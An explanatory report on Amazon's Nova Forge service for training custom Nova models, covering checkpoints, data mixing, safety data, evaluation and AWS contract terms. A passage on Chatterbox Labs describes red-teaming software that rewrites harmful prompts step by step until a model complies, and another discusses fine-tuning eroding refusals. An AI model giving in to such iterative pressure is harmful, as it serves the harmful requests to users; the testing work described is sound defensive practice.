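# Amazon Nova Forge and Its Responsible-AI Terms for Custom Models

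## What Nova Forge is and how a custom model is built

Amazon Nova Forge is a subscription service for training custom versions of Nova, Amazon's family of AI models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, launched it on 2 December 2025 at re:Invent, its annual conference. A subscriber (the builder) gets access to copies of Nova saved partway through training, continues the training with its own data, and runs the resulting custom model on Amazon's servers. Amazon markets such a model as a "Novella".

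Companies could adapt AI models to their own data before Forge, but Forge lets them add that data earlier in training. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how language models are built.

### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted that text (the loss, L), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

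new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each shift. With a high learning rate, a batch of text can change the model a lot.

In pre-training, the model learns language, facts and some ability to reason from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). The learning rate stays high for most of this stage and then falls. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as material from a specialist field. Post-training turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favour those that score higher. Fine-tuning a commercial model usually means another round of post-training on a finished model.

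A model's skills all share the same weights, so training it on new data can damage skills it already has. If a company trains a general model only on dermatology records, the loss measures only how well the model predicts those records. The loss doesn't rise when the model gets worse at arithmetic or stops following instructions. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

### The gap Amazon says Forge fills

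AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* placed the service between two unsatisfying options. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a fully trained model, which is hard to steer towards a new domain. Training from scratch costs more than most organizations can pay. A company can instead continue pre-training a model on its own text, but the model then tends to forget what it learned before. Amazon's launch article extended the point to open-weight models, which anyone can download but which come without their original training data. This is a real disadvantage because a company can mix public text into its training run but not the data the model originally learned from.

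Amazon calls the Nova Forge approach "open training". Builders get access to Nova at several stages of training and may blend Amazon's training data with their own at each stage. The access is more limited than "open" suggests, because it is for paying subscribers, who do the work inside AWS and get no general licence to take Nova elsewhere.

### Getting access

The builder requests a subscription on the Nova Forge page of SageMaker AI, AWS's platform for training models. According to the February 2026 version of AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, Amazon's Nova team then approves the request by email, and the builder adds a "forge-subscription" tag to the role (an AWS identity with a set of permissions) that runs its training cluster. The tag gives access to the checkpoints, which are saved copies of Nova. By September 2026 the order had changed. According to *Amazon Nova Forge*, a page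 of AWS's user guide, the builder adds the tag to its sign-in role before requesting access.

The subscription costs $100,000 a year, according to CNBC's launch-day story, which Newsio reposted. The fee does not cover help from Amazon's engineers. AWS does not list the price on its public pricing page and directs customers to the console for it. Standard computing charges can also apply, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (HyperPod is the SageMaker service for clusters that run large training jobs). Fine-tuning Nova 2 Lite requires at least four p5.48xlarge GPU servers, according to AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the most detailed guide to the process.

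### Choosing a checkpoint

The builder picks the starting point, and the amount and kind of data it owns should decide the choice. The guide's advice, as of June 2026, comes to this:

| The builder's data | Amount | Method | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw domain text | 1 trillion tokens or more | Continued pre-training | End of the high-learning-rate stage |
| Raw domain text | 100 billion tokens or more | Mid-training | End of the high-learning-rate stage |
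| Less raw text, or worked reasoning | 1 billion tokens or more | Mid-training | Nova base model |
| Prompts with good answers | 1,000 examples or more | Supervised fine-tuning | Nova base model |

Few organizations own a trillion tokens of anything, so the top row is for a handful of customers.

At re:Invent, Karan Bhandarkar, a product manager on the Forge team, said that Forge lets builders start from an earlier stage of training than open-weight base models do. Developers release those models after the learning rate has dropped, he said, whereas a Forge builder can start while it is still high (automatic transcript posted by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). That is true of first-generation Nova, whose earliest checkpoint comes from the end of the high-rate stage. For Nova 2 Lite, the earliest checkpoint that AWS lists comes after the rate has been lowered. A builder can raise the rate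 again, but so can anyone with an open-weight base model. For Nova 2 Lite, the case for Forge therefore depends more on Amazon's data.

Amazon decides which checkpoints exist and what went into them. The early checkpoints have not been through the last stage of training, which includes safety training.

### Mixing data

Data mixing is the remedy for forgetting. The builder sets a share p of the training mix to come from its own data, and the rest comes from Amazon's, divided among categories such as code, planning and instruction following. In effect the training run minimizes

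L = p × L(builder) + (1 − p) × Σ wₖ L(k)

where wₖ is the weight of category k in Amazon's part, and the weights add up to 1. The old skills are back in the sum, so the loss rises when the model loses them. In AWS's example for Nova 2 Lite, half the mix is the builder's. Code makes up 10% of Amazon's half, or 5% of the whole, and a category of reasoning examples for instruction following takes 45% of it.

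The builder controls these percentages. *Amazon Nova Forge SDK*, AWS's documentation for the service's software kit, gives the range of p as 0 to 100%. Amazon chooses what is in each category, and the system fixes which dataset catalogue a job uses.

In Amazon's own test, a model had to sort customer feedback into 1,420 categories. HKU SPACE's *Nova Forge SDK series part 2*, a repost of an AWS article, reports a gain of 12 points in F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), with results on a general knowledge test staying close to where they started. An open-source model trained on the customer data alone lost nearly all its general ability. Because the two models differed in both the base model and the training recipe, this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from mixing in Amazon's data. A cleaner comparison would train the same Nova checkpoint with and without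 that data, which a builder can do and probably should.

### Supervised fine-tuning

For supervised fine-tuning the builder writes or collects prompts with the answers it wants. Training then lowers

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model, given prompt x and the answer so far, puts high probability on the next token yₜ of the right answer. AWS suggests thousands to tens of thousands of examples per task and warns builders not to use the method to teach new facts or jargon, which is a job for continued pre-training or for looking documents up at the time of the question. The builder can update all the weights or only a small add-on to them (a technique called LoRA), which is cheaper and suits small datasets.

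According to the guide, not everyone needs the special features. A builder who cares only about its own task should fine-tune the finished Nova model without mixing in Amazon data. A builder who also wants the model to keep its general ability should start from an earlier checkpoint and try short runs with 10, 25, 50 and 75% Amazon data.

The builder owns the examples, adjusts the settings, and runs Amazon's training code through configuration files called recipes. Bhandarkar said the recipes run on the same code that trained Nova.

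### Reinforcement learning with the builder's own rewards

Some tasks have no single right answer for a model to copy, but their answers can still be scored. For example, a chemist may not know the best molecule but may have software that estimates how good a proposed one is. A reward function turns such a judgement into a number, and reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

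Bhandarkar said that customers usually upload a short script, or have another model act as judge, and the provider runs everything. A laboratory's simulators don't fit in a short script. With Forge, the training job sends the model's output to the builder's own systems, which calculate a score and send it back. For tasks with many steps, the builder can run the whole sequence of model actions and environment responses, with the score coming at the end. Cosine AI, a London start-up that makes coding agents, helped design this part so that it could train with the tools it already used in production.

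The builder has more control at this step than at any other. It defines what counts as good, and Amazon's training loop optimizes for that definition, including any mistakes in it. As of May 2026, the software kit offered this kind of training only for Nova 2 models.

Forge subscribers can also use what Amazon calls a responsible AI toolkit, which shapes and tests a model's safety behaviour.

### Deployment, and where the weights stay

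The builder can deploy the finished model on Bedrock, the AWS service for calling AI models, or on a SageMaker endpoint, a server that answers requests. On Bedrock it appears as a private model, and on-demand use costs the same as for the standard Nova model it came from.

In March 2026, AWS stated that HyperPod stores Nova checkpoints in a service-managed storage bucket, encrypted with SageMaker-managed keys, and that customers could not use their own keys there. The two uses it named for the stored checkpoints were evaluation jobs and Bedrock. In its launch article, Amazon promised customers "exclusive use of their model securely hosted on AWS", which covers use of the model but not possession of its weights. The service terms forbid extracting the weights. A builder should therefore assume that its custom model can't be exported and will run only on AWS.

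This is hard to reconcile with AWS's current product page, *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, which says that "Every model you build stays yours". That can be literally true of an open-weight model, but a Nova model is the customer's only in the sense that nobody else gets to use it.

### What customers report

All the published results come from Amazon or from customers that Amazon chose to feature.

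Reddit has given the most detail. Its engineer Rosa Català said at re:Invent that a fine-tuned Nova model for content moderation had raised precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) by 26 percentage points and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model catches) by 16 percent, while replacing several systems. Reddit then went back to a pre-training checkpoint and mixed its own data with Amazon's, and Català reported 25% fewer missed threats. For a model that had been catching 80 of every 100 threats, that would mean catching 85.

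Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, says its version of Nova 2 Lite beat large language models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 20–50% at predicting the properties of molecules, and matched or beat several specialized chemistry models. Amazon went further on stage, saying the model outperformed every other language model of any size on Nimbus's tasks. Nimbus's own wording is safer to quote.

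These numbers are weaker evidence for open training than they first seem. Nimbus used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it did not need an early checkpoint. Reddit's 26 points also came from fine-tuning. Amazon's central idea is supported by Reddit's 25%, an unquantified success at Nomura Research Institute with a financial model for Japan, and a gain of about 10% on a shopping benchmark by Amazon's own Stores team. That is some evidence, but not much for a service whose selling point is access to early checkpoints.

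### Is it a frontier model?

At launch, the Nova 2 model that builders could train with Forge was Nova 2 Lite. Amazon described it as a fast, cost-effective model for everyday work and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash 2.5, the small, cheap models of their families. Amazon's slogan for Forge is "build your own frontier models", though the industry uses "frontier" for the most capable models in existence. Amazon gave subscribers "early access" to its stronger models, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, and suggested that these would also be a basis for Novellas. Nine months after launch, AWS's *Amazon Nova recipes*, in a version of 30 August 2026, still listed Lite as the only Nova 2 model for customization.

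A small model can still beat a large one at a narrow task. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries says its custom Nova 2 Lite outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one measure of code written for its own systems and by 16 on another. These results don't make it a frontier model. The comparison is also dated, since Amazon (2026) already classed the later Claude Opus 4.8 as previous-generation when it released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. A builder gets a specialist version of a mid-range model, with most of the training already done by Amazon, which may well be more useful to many companies than a frontier model.

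### What changed in 2026

In late July 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun winding down most of its flagship Nova models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026), relaying the report, named Premier, Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that existing customers keep their support but the models are no longer a development priority. Omni had been one of the two early-access models that Amazon used to sell Forge subscriptions.

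Nova Forge survived Amazon's cuts to its in-house AI models. It will stay supported, along with Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic and the agent service Nova Act, according to *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's fuller account of the press report by 李. Several employees said Amazon had disclosed almost nothing about its plans for the Nova line. An Amazon spokesperson said the company keeps supporting models that customers have in production and gives customers clear migration paths.

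The product page has also changed, and on 5 December 2026 it invited customers to choose among open-weight models, Ergo and Nova, with recipes from an "AWS Forge team" for Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen. This is partly a change of emphasis, since CNBC had reported at launch that Forge customers could also refine open-weight models, though without training data from Amazon. Nova Forge is still the name for the part that offers early Nova checkpoints and Amazon's data. By October AWS had deprecated its separate software kit, and a notice in *Amazon Nova Forge SDK* directed users to the general SageMaker kit.

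Builders can still train Nova 2 Lite, which is on the August list and is among the models that the July report says Amazon will maintain. The status of the first-generation Micro, Lite and Pro is less clear. The May and June 2026 guides included them, and the August page still links to recipes for that generation, but the July report does not list them among the models Amazon will maintain. A builder starting on one of those three would do well to get Amazon's support dates in writing first.

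## Setting and testing the safety behaviour of a custom model

Training a model on new data can change how it responds to dangerous requests, even when the data is harmless. Amazon offers its responsible AI toolkit to help builders control this. In its supervised fine-tuning guide, as of June 2026, AWS divides the toolkit into training data, evaluation benchmarks and runtime controls. Builders can include the training data, a category called "rai" (responsible AI), when they mix Amazon's data with their own. The benchmarks test how well a model rejects harmful requests, and the runtime controls moderate its answers while it is in use.

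AWS documents the "rai" data, the benchmarks and the runtime controls unevenly. It describes the data in a sentence or two, as cases and scenarios about ethical principles, safety and responsible deployment. AWS's *Evaluating your SageMaker AI-trained model* lists 15 benchmarks, one of which, "strong_reject", tests safety. The runtime controls are on by default, and a builder needs Amazon's agreement to change them. The guide sorts the content these controls moderate into four broad categories but gives no error rates.

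Amazon says the toolkit is meant to align custom models with its own guidelines for Nova. For the first generation of Nova models, AWS's *Responsible use* lists the content that Amazon moderates, including anything that promotes violence, self-harm, malware or discrimination. The list also covers trade in alcohol and tobacco, profanity, and nudity outside a scientific, educational or reference setting. Some legitimate businesses deal in these, so it makes sense for a builder to check the list before assuming that Amazon's guidelines suit its product.

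### How Amazon's description changed

On launch day, Amazon described the toolkit in three ways. AWS invited customers to configure "the safety and content moderation settings" of their model in its launch post and promised "custom safety guardrails" in its short announcement. Amazon's launch article used the term "safety controls". AWS's developer guide still used the guardrails wording in May 2026.

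By September, AWS's Nova user guide described a toolkit for aligning models to "Amazon Nova's responsible AI guidelines" during training and for moderating their answers in use. On 5 December 2026, the AWS product page, which now also covers Ergo and open-weight models, had one line about "responsible AI tools" and did not explain which tools work with which models.

The two wordings come from different pages, so the difference doesn't prove that the product changed. The documented tools only let builders choose how much of Amazon's safety data to use and, with approval, relax Amazon's moderation. The new wording describes this better than "custom safety guardrails", which suggests that builders can write their own rules. A bank that never wants its model to recommend a stock would have to train it not to, with its own examples or reward function, or block such answers with separate software.

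### Content moderation settings

Some businesses need a model to handle material that Nova would normally refuse. A security firm may have to analyse malware, for example, and a social network has to process abuse. AWS introduced the content moderation settings for such customers on 21 October 2025, six weeks before Forge, in AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Customers with an approved business use can adjust moderation in four areas:

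| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous activities, weapons, controlled substances |
| Sensitive content | Profanity, nudity, bullying |
| Fairness | Bias and cultural considerations |
| Security | Cybercrime, malware, malicious content |

According to the June guide from AWS, a customer can have looser moderation for security alone, for the other three areas together, or for all four. A publisher that only wants its model to write swearing in dialogue would therefore also get looser moderation of weapons, drugs and bias, and would need to test for the side effects.

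Protections for children and privacy stay on in every configuration. Customers apply through their AWS account manager, and neither the announcement nor the guide gives the criteria for approval.

*Teaching models to forget*, an article by Hu on AWS's AI blog, describes the technique behind the settings as unlearning. Broadly, Amazon retrains the model to refuse less, rather than just switching off a filter, while trying to preserve the quality of its answers.

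Few Forge customers can use the settings. In February 2026, AWS limited them to Nova Lite 1.0 and Nova Pro 1.0. According to the June guide, they also work only when Bedrock is used on demand in the N. Virginia region. They do not cover Nova 2 Lite, so a builder who needs them would have to choose an older model whose future is uncertain after Amazon's cuts to the Nova line.

### How much safety data goes into a training run

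The builder sets the "rai" share in the training recipe. The share is a percentage of Amazon's part of the mix and not of the whole, so it is easy to overestimate. For a run of N examples, with a share p from the builder and a weight w for "rai":

safety examples = N × (1 − p) × w

Suppose that a run uses 10,000 examples, half of them from Amazon, and that the builder gives "rai" a tenth of Amazon's half. The run then contains 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 500 safety examples. AWS's sample recipes, which also take half their data from the builder, contain far fewer:

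| Sample recipe | Safety share of Amazon's half | Safety examples per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0, text | 1% | 50 |
| Nova 2.0, text | 1.5% | 75 |
| Nova 1.0, multimodal | 3% | 150 |
| Nova 2.0, multimodal | None listed | 0 |

The Nova 2.0 text figure includes 0.5% from "reasoning-rai", a category of worked reasoning about safety. The Nova 2.0 multimodal recipe, for training on images and video as well as text, has no safety category. It may still contain a few safety examples, because Amazon fills the recipe's general text category from the text datasets.

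The sample mix in AWS's *Nova Data Mixing*, part of the newer software documentation, is 70% customer data, and the rest is code and mathematics. A customer who copies it will train on none of Amazon's safety data. "Rai", the category for that data, is not on the page's list of categories, but the list ends in "etc.", so it may still be available.

Fifty "rai" examples in 10,000 are probably too few to make a model respond safely on their own. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 500 examples in the worked case make up 5% of the training set, while AWS's first-generation text recipe uses 0.5%. The comparison is rough because AWS does not state how many "rai" examples are refusals.

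The safety training a custom model needs also depends on its starting checkpoint. A finished Nova model has already had Amazon's safety training, so the "rai" data only has to maintain it. AWS advises starting from an early checkpoint to keep general ability, but an early checkpoint has had no safety training. The "rai" examples and any safety examples the builders write themselves may then be all the safety training the model gets.

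Adding more safety data does not always help. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on school mathematics problems. A small number of examples from a dataset called Aegis greatly reduced the success rate of harmful prompts, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With a second dataset, BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share grew, perhaps because the examples were of poor quality. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A builder cannot know in advance which of these datasets Amazon's resembles, so it should train with several shares and test each resulting model.

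### Does data mixing preserve safety?

In its launch post, AWS claimed that data mixing helps a model keep its "safety benefits" as well as its general skills. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) gives a good reason to expect this, because it treats the loss of safety after fine-tuning as a form of catastrophic forgetting. If that is right, including examples of refusals in the training data should preserve them, just as including arithmetic problems preserves arithmetic skills.

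Data mixing protects only the behaviours that the mixed data covers. If the "rai" weight is zero, the training loss has no safety term, so training does not directly penalize the model for losing its ability to refuse harmful requests.

Amazon's published evaluations of data mixing measure other things. The most detailed is AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence*, published on 2 March 2026, which describes the customer-feedback test in full. The team trained on 14,511 customer comments and tested on 861 others. It also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. AWS reported these results for Nova 2 Lite:

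| Training data | F1 on customer feedback | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Customer data only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 75% customer, 25% Amazon | 0.50 | 0.74 |

This comparison uses the same base model with and without Amazon's data, unlike the comparison with an open-source model. It is good evidence that mixing in Amazon's data protects general knowledge, although it also lowered F1 on the customer's task by about 5 points. The comparison includes no safety test.

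AWS's April guide to data mixing recommends that builders test their models on MMLU, IFEval (which measures how exactly a model follows instructions) and their own task, according to a summary on the site AWS News Feed. A high IFEval score doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow harmful ones.

Studies of other models show why the gap matters. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) measured medical safety in Japanese using three-turn adversarial conversations. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, it compared two medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, with the general-purpose Qwen3 models from which they were made. The safety score fell by 20% for the smaller model (from 5.60 to 4.50) and by 24% for the larger one (from 6.40 to 4.85), so the larger size did not protect against the loss. Some of the loss could reflect weaker Japanese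 after fine-tuning, and the size of the drop may not carry over to Nova models trained on Amazon's mix.

Specialist training can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical versions of several models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their general-purpose counterparts, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. The paper suggests that training a model to comply with clinical requests can weaken its refusals unless the developers design against this.

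AWS cautions in the June guide that changing the base model or continuing its pre-training "can impact safety, fairness, and other properties of the new model". Amazon's claim about data mixing is plausible if the mix has enough good safety data, but Amazon's published evaluations don't show that the claim holds for Nova.

### The tests with Chatterbox Labs

Amazon tested the safety of Nova 2 repeatedly while building it. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how Amazon's Nova responsible AI team worked with Chatterbox Labs, which makes software for testing AI models. The software can run on the developer's own infrastructure, so Amazon did not have to hand over unfinished models.

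The two teams ran the testing software after every major checkpoint. It rewrites a harmful prompt step by step until the model gives a harmful answer or the software runs out of variations. Chatterbox did not show Amazon the test prompts, and the training team received only high-level findings about strengths and weaknesses. This made it harder to train the model specifically to pass the test.

The main lesson was that safety does not improve automatically from one checkpoint to the next. Capabilities tend to grow with larger models and better data, but the developers had to calibrate refusals during training so that the model would decline harmful requests but not harmless ones. This matters to builders because a custom model is in effect one more checkpoint, made after Amazon's testing ended.

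The report is much weaker as evidence of how safe Nova 2 is. It gives no scores and is visibly unfinished. Three sentences break off midway, and the only text under one of the lessons is a question about whether there is a data point to support it. The report calls Chatterbox's assessment independent, although two of the report's four authors work for Chatterbox.

### What to check before and after training

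AWS makes builders responsible for testing the whole application on data that represents its real use, and for deciding whether the results are good enough. A builder should choose the test prompts and the pass mark before training, so that the results can't influence them. Like Chatterbox, it should also keep the prompts away from the people who train the model.

The finished Nova model is the right baseline for safety tests, even for a builder who starts from an early checkpoint. A model fresh from pre-training tends to continue a question instead of answering it, and AWS advises against standard question-and-answer tests at that stage. Refusal tests also provide little information until the model has learned to follow instructions.

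The easiest test to start with is the "strong_reject" benchmark, which reports how often the custom model declines harmful requests compared with the base model, and whether the difference is statistically significant. But AWS provides no file of the individual answers for this test, so the builder can't see which requests the model complied with. The test also can't detect over-refusal, because a model that declined everything would score well.

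The builder therefore also needs its own test set. AWS's evaluation tools will run one and save each answer, but their standard scores mostly measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer. This is a poor way to detect refusals because a model can refuse in many ways. People should read a sample of the answers, and a separate AI model can grade the rest.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) has a design worth copying. It fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems, measured refusals on 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts from public benchmarks, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different family, graded the answers because keyword matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models. With 420 prompts and a refusal rate near 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage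 points either way, so a one-point drop is weak evidence of a real change.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety prompts and that automatic graders are unreliable at judging such answers. They also found that conclusions about safety could change with the benchmark or the judge.

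In AWS's customer-feedback test, the open-source Qwen model scored 0.0038 on MMLU after training on customer data alone. Random guessing would score about 0.25. In AWS's published example, the model answered an algebra question in the format of the feedback task. A model this damaged might answer a dangerous request with harmless nonsense that a grader counts as a refusal.

These checks cover the main ways in which a custom model can go wrong:

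| Check | When | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Count the safety examples in the recipe | Before training | None, or only a few dozen for a model that starts from an early checkpoint |
| Harmful prompts, on the finished Nova model and the custom model | Before and after | Refusals fall by more than the margin of error |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Before and after | Refusals rise |
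| MMLU, IFEval and a read through sample answers | Before and after | Scores collapse or answers stop making sense, which also makes the safety scores unreliable |
| Conversations in which the user keeps pressing | Before and after | The model refuses at first and then gives in |
| A second benchmark and a second judge | After training | The verdict on safety changes |
| Prompts from the builder's real use | After training | Harmful or wrong answers that public benchmarks did not reveal |
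| The same prompts on the deployed model | Before release to users | Harmful answers get past the runtime controls, or the controls block answers that users need |

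## What builders agree to and how Amazon enforces it

AWS recommends that builders test their custom models, but it can hold them only to the terms of their contract, which spans several documents.

Builders' main contract with AWS is the Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). It incorporates the Acceptable Use Policy, which sets rules for all AWS products (AWS, 2021), and the service terms, which cover particular products. Clause 1.2 of the service terms of 11 May 2026 requires customers to comply with the technical documentation, and clause 1.23 makes them responsible for obeying the law and the Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2026), a short set of rules (AWS, 2025).

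| Document | Version | Main duties for a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Service terms | 11 May 2026 | Follow the documentation, leave the weights where they are, don't use output to train other models |
| Responsible AI Policy | 13 January 2025 | Avoid seven banned uses; assess risks, test and add human oversight for "consequential decisions" |
| Acceptable Use Policy | 1 July 2021 | No crime, incitement to violence, child exploitation, hacking or spam |
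| Customer Agreement | 1 June 2026 | Answer for what end users do; cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about the builder's use |
| Documentation | Whatever is current | Comply with the user and developer guides |

If the documents conflict, the service terms prevail over the Customer Agreement, and the Customer Agreement prevails over the other policies it incorporates. Some customers have a separate agreement with AWS whose terms may differ.

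AWS can change the terms by posting a new version on its site, and customers are responsible for checking. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*, a log from a company that monitors contracts, lists 16 important changes between 9 May and October 2026. The October change renumbered the SageMaker AI section, so clauses 60.3.8 and 60.3.9, the two written for Forge, may now have other numbers. None of the log's summaries mentions a new duty for Forge builders, but they are brief, so a builder should read the current text before signing.

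### Limits on use

The Responsible AI Policy bans uses such as deliberate disinformation, unlawful tracking, impersonation without consent, and letting a weapon kill without human control. It also contains the only clear testing requirement that applies to Forge. Customers who use AI for "consequential decisions", meaning those that affect a person's fundamental rights, health or safety, must assess the risks and put in place appropriate testing, human oversight and other safeguards. AWS's examples include medical diagnosis, hiring, lending and legal advice.

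This duty depends on how the builder uses the model, not on how the builder trained it or what it can do. A bank has to test a custom model that screens loan applications. A software company whose model only writes code for its engineers probably doesn't have to, even if the company started from an early checkpoint and used no safety data.

In clause 50.6, AWS states that its AI services are not intended for critical systems or hazardous environments where they could cause death, serious injury or damage. They may support healthcare but shouldn't make clinical decisions by themselves. The clause mainly makes customers liable if they go ahead anyway, which is weaker than a ban.

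Clause 50.5 prohibits customers from generating content "for the express purpose of training an AI model", except where the service permits it. Forge must permit some of this, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers. The clearest breach would be to have a custom model answer thousands of prompts and then train an open-weight model on the answers, which would otherwise be an obvious way to copy the custom model's skills for use outside AWS. It's less clear whether a builder may later train on answers that its model produced in ordinary work, since the builder didn't generate them for training.

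### Control over the model

Under clause 60.3.8, the builder has exclusive use of its custom model, and AWS will not access or use the model except as necessary to provide the service or obey the law. Clause 50.3 lists the AI services whose customer content AWS may use to improve its own technology, and the list includes neither Nova nor Forge. These are good terms for a company with valuable data, but they leave AWS without a clear right to run its own safety tests on a custom model, unless it counts those tests as necessary to provide the service.

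Clause 50.11 bans attempts to extract a model's weights or to reproduce the training data of AWS's AI services, so a builder can't give the weights to outside safety researchers. Checking whether a model has memorized personal data from Amazon's part of the training mix might also breach the clause.

The Customer Agreement gives builders some protection if Amazon retires the model they depend on. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a generally available "material functionality" that the customer is using. The agreement does not define the phrase, so a builder should ask whether it covers a single checkpoint. AWS can also end the whole agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. The builder could normally retrieve its own data for another 30 days, but clause 50.11 would stop it from taking the weights.

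### The copyright indemnity

Clause 50.10 commits AWS to defend customers against third-party claims that the output of certain AI services infringes the third party's intellectual property, and to pay any settlement or final judgment, with no cap. The May terms list Nova Forge models as covered, and a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that they were still listed on 20 August.

An exception for customization removes much of this cover. AWS owes nothing if the customer customized the model and the infringement "would not have occurred but for" the customization. Every Forge model is customized, so AWS covers an infringing passage only if Nova would have produced it without the builder's training. If the model learned the passage from the builder's own data, the builder has to pay.

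Many disputes would fall between those two cases. For example, standard Nova might reproduce a page of a novel once in 1,000 attempts, and a custom model trained on similar fiction once in 10. The builder's training made copying 100 times more likely, but Nova could have produced the page without it. The clause doesn't settle who pays. It also doesn't specify whether to compare the custom model with the finished Nova model or with the checkpoint the builder started from.

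Proving this may also be awkward. The builder must keep enough records for AWS to judge whether it qualifies, and the obvious evidence is runs in which standard Nova produces the disputed text. If that text was in Amazon's training data, those runs closely resemble the attempts to reproduce it that clause 50.11 bans. The builder should ask AWS for written permission or ask it to run the comparison itself.

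The indemnity also excludes trademark claims, infringing inputs, and customers who failed to enable available filters or disregarded instructions. A builder that loses the indemnity may have to indemnify AWS instead, because the service terms class output as the customer's content, and the Customer Agreement requires the customer to defend AWS against claims that the customer's content infringes.

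### Does the documentation create a duty to test?

Clause 1.2 requires customers to "comply with current technical documentation", including the user guides. Read literally, this could make all of AWS's advice on testing and human oversight contractually binding.

In the user guide for first-generation Nova, AWS writes that customers "must" assess risks, test and add human oversight. This sentence appears under the heading "Recommendations", but that makes little difference for consequential decisions because the Responsible AI Policy imposes the same duty.

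For other uses, the most relevant document is AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a service card dated 2 December 2025 that describes the model's uses, limits and test results. AWS makes customers who customize the model responsible for testing it and adding guardrails so that it continues to meet "their safety and responsible AI requirements". Because customers set these requirements themselves, a builder could choose very weak ones and meet them, even if clause 1.2 makes this sentence binding. AWS also cautions that some of the card does not apply to models customized through SageMaker AI, but it does not specify which parts.

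Most of the remaining advice uses "should", but AWS makes testing an explicit duty elsewhere. Under clause 50.15.3, customers of AgentCore Payments, a service that lets AI agents make payments, "will" test, monitor and implement safeguards appropriate to their use. Clause 1.2 also predates Forge, since AWS (2025) used the same words in its terms of 8 August 2025. The clause is more naturally read as requiring builders to follow the technical instructions for running AWS products, but not the advice in the guides.

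Ignoring the advice can still have consequences. A builder that disregards instructions risks losing its copyright indemnity. Under the Acceptable Use Policy, AWS may also consider a customer's processes for preventing prohibited content when it decides whether there was a violation.

In the service card, AWS recommends that several people judge each test answer, that builders retest when the kind of prompts changes, and that they consider telling users about the AI. AWS also says Nova's guardrails are intended for only 15 languages. Polish is not one of them, so a builder with Polish-speaking users can't rely on English results.

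The card's safety scores are a useful baseline, but they are for the standard model running on Bedrock, so a builder can't present them as scores for its own custom model. AWS reports safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and to over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts with the guardrails in place. The second result could include up to about 425 unsafe responses, even before any customization.

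### How AWS enforces the rules

Clause 60.3.9 allows AWS to run automated abuse detection on Forge models deployed on SageMaker endpoints. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, in a copy from April 2026, explains the process:

1. Classifiers may check what users send to the model and what it answers. They assign each harmful item a type of harm and a level of confidence.
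2. AWS uses the results to look for possible violations and recurring behaviour. No person reviews the inputs or outputs, and the endpoint service does not store them.
3. If the system finds apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it blocks the request. AWS may report the incident to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organization, or another authority.
4. After detecting a possible violation of any kind, AWS may ask the builder about its use of the service and its compliance with the terms.
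5. If the builder doesn't respond, or is unwilling or unable to comply, AWS may suspend its access.

AWS may also bill the builder for a failed job if automated tests find that the model's responses are inconsistent with its terms.

The lack of human review protects confidentiality but makes mistakes harder to correct. When AWS asks about a pattern of flagged requests, it has the classifier's labels but no stored text to check them against, so the builder will need its own logs to show what happened. AWS gives no error rates for the classifiers and no threshold for when it starts an inquiry.

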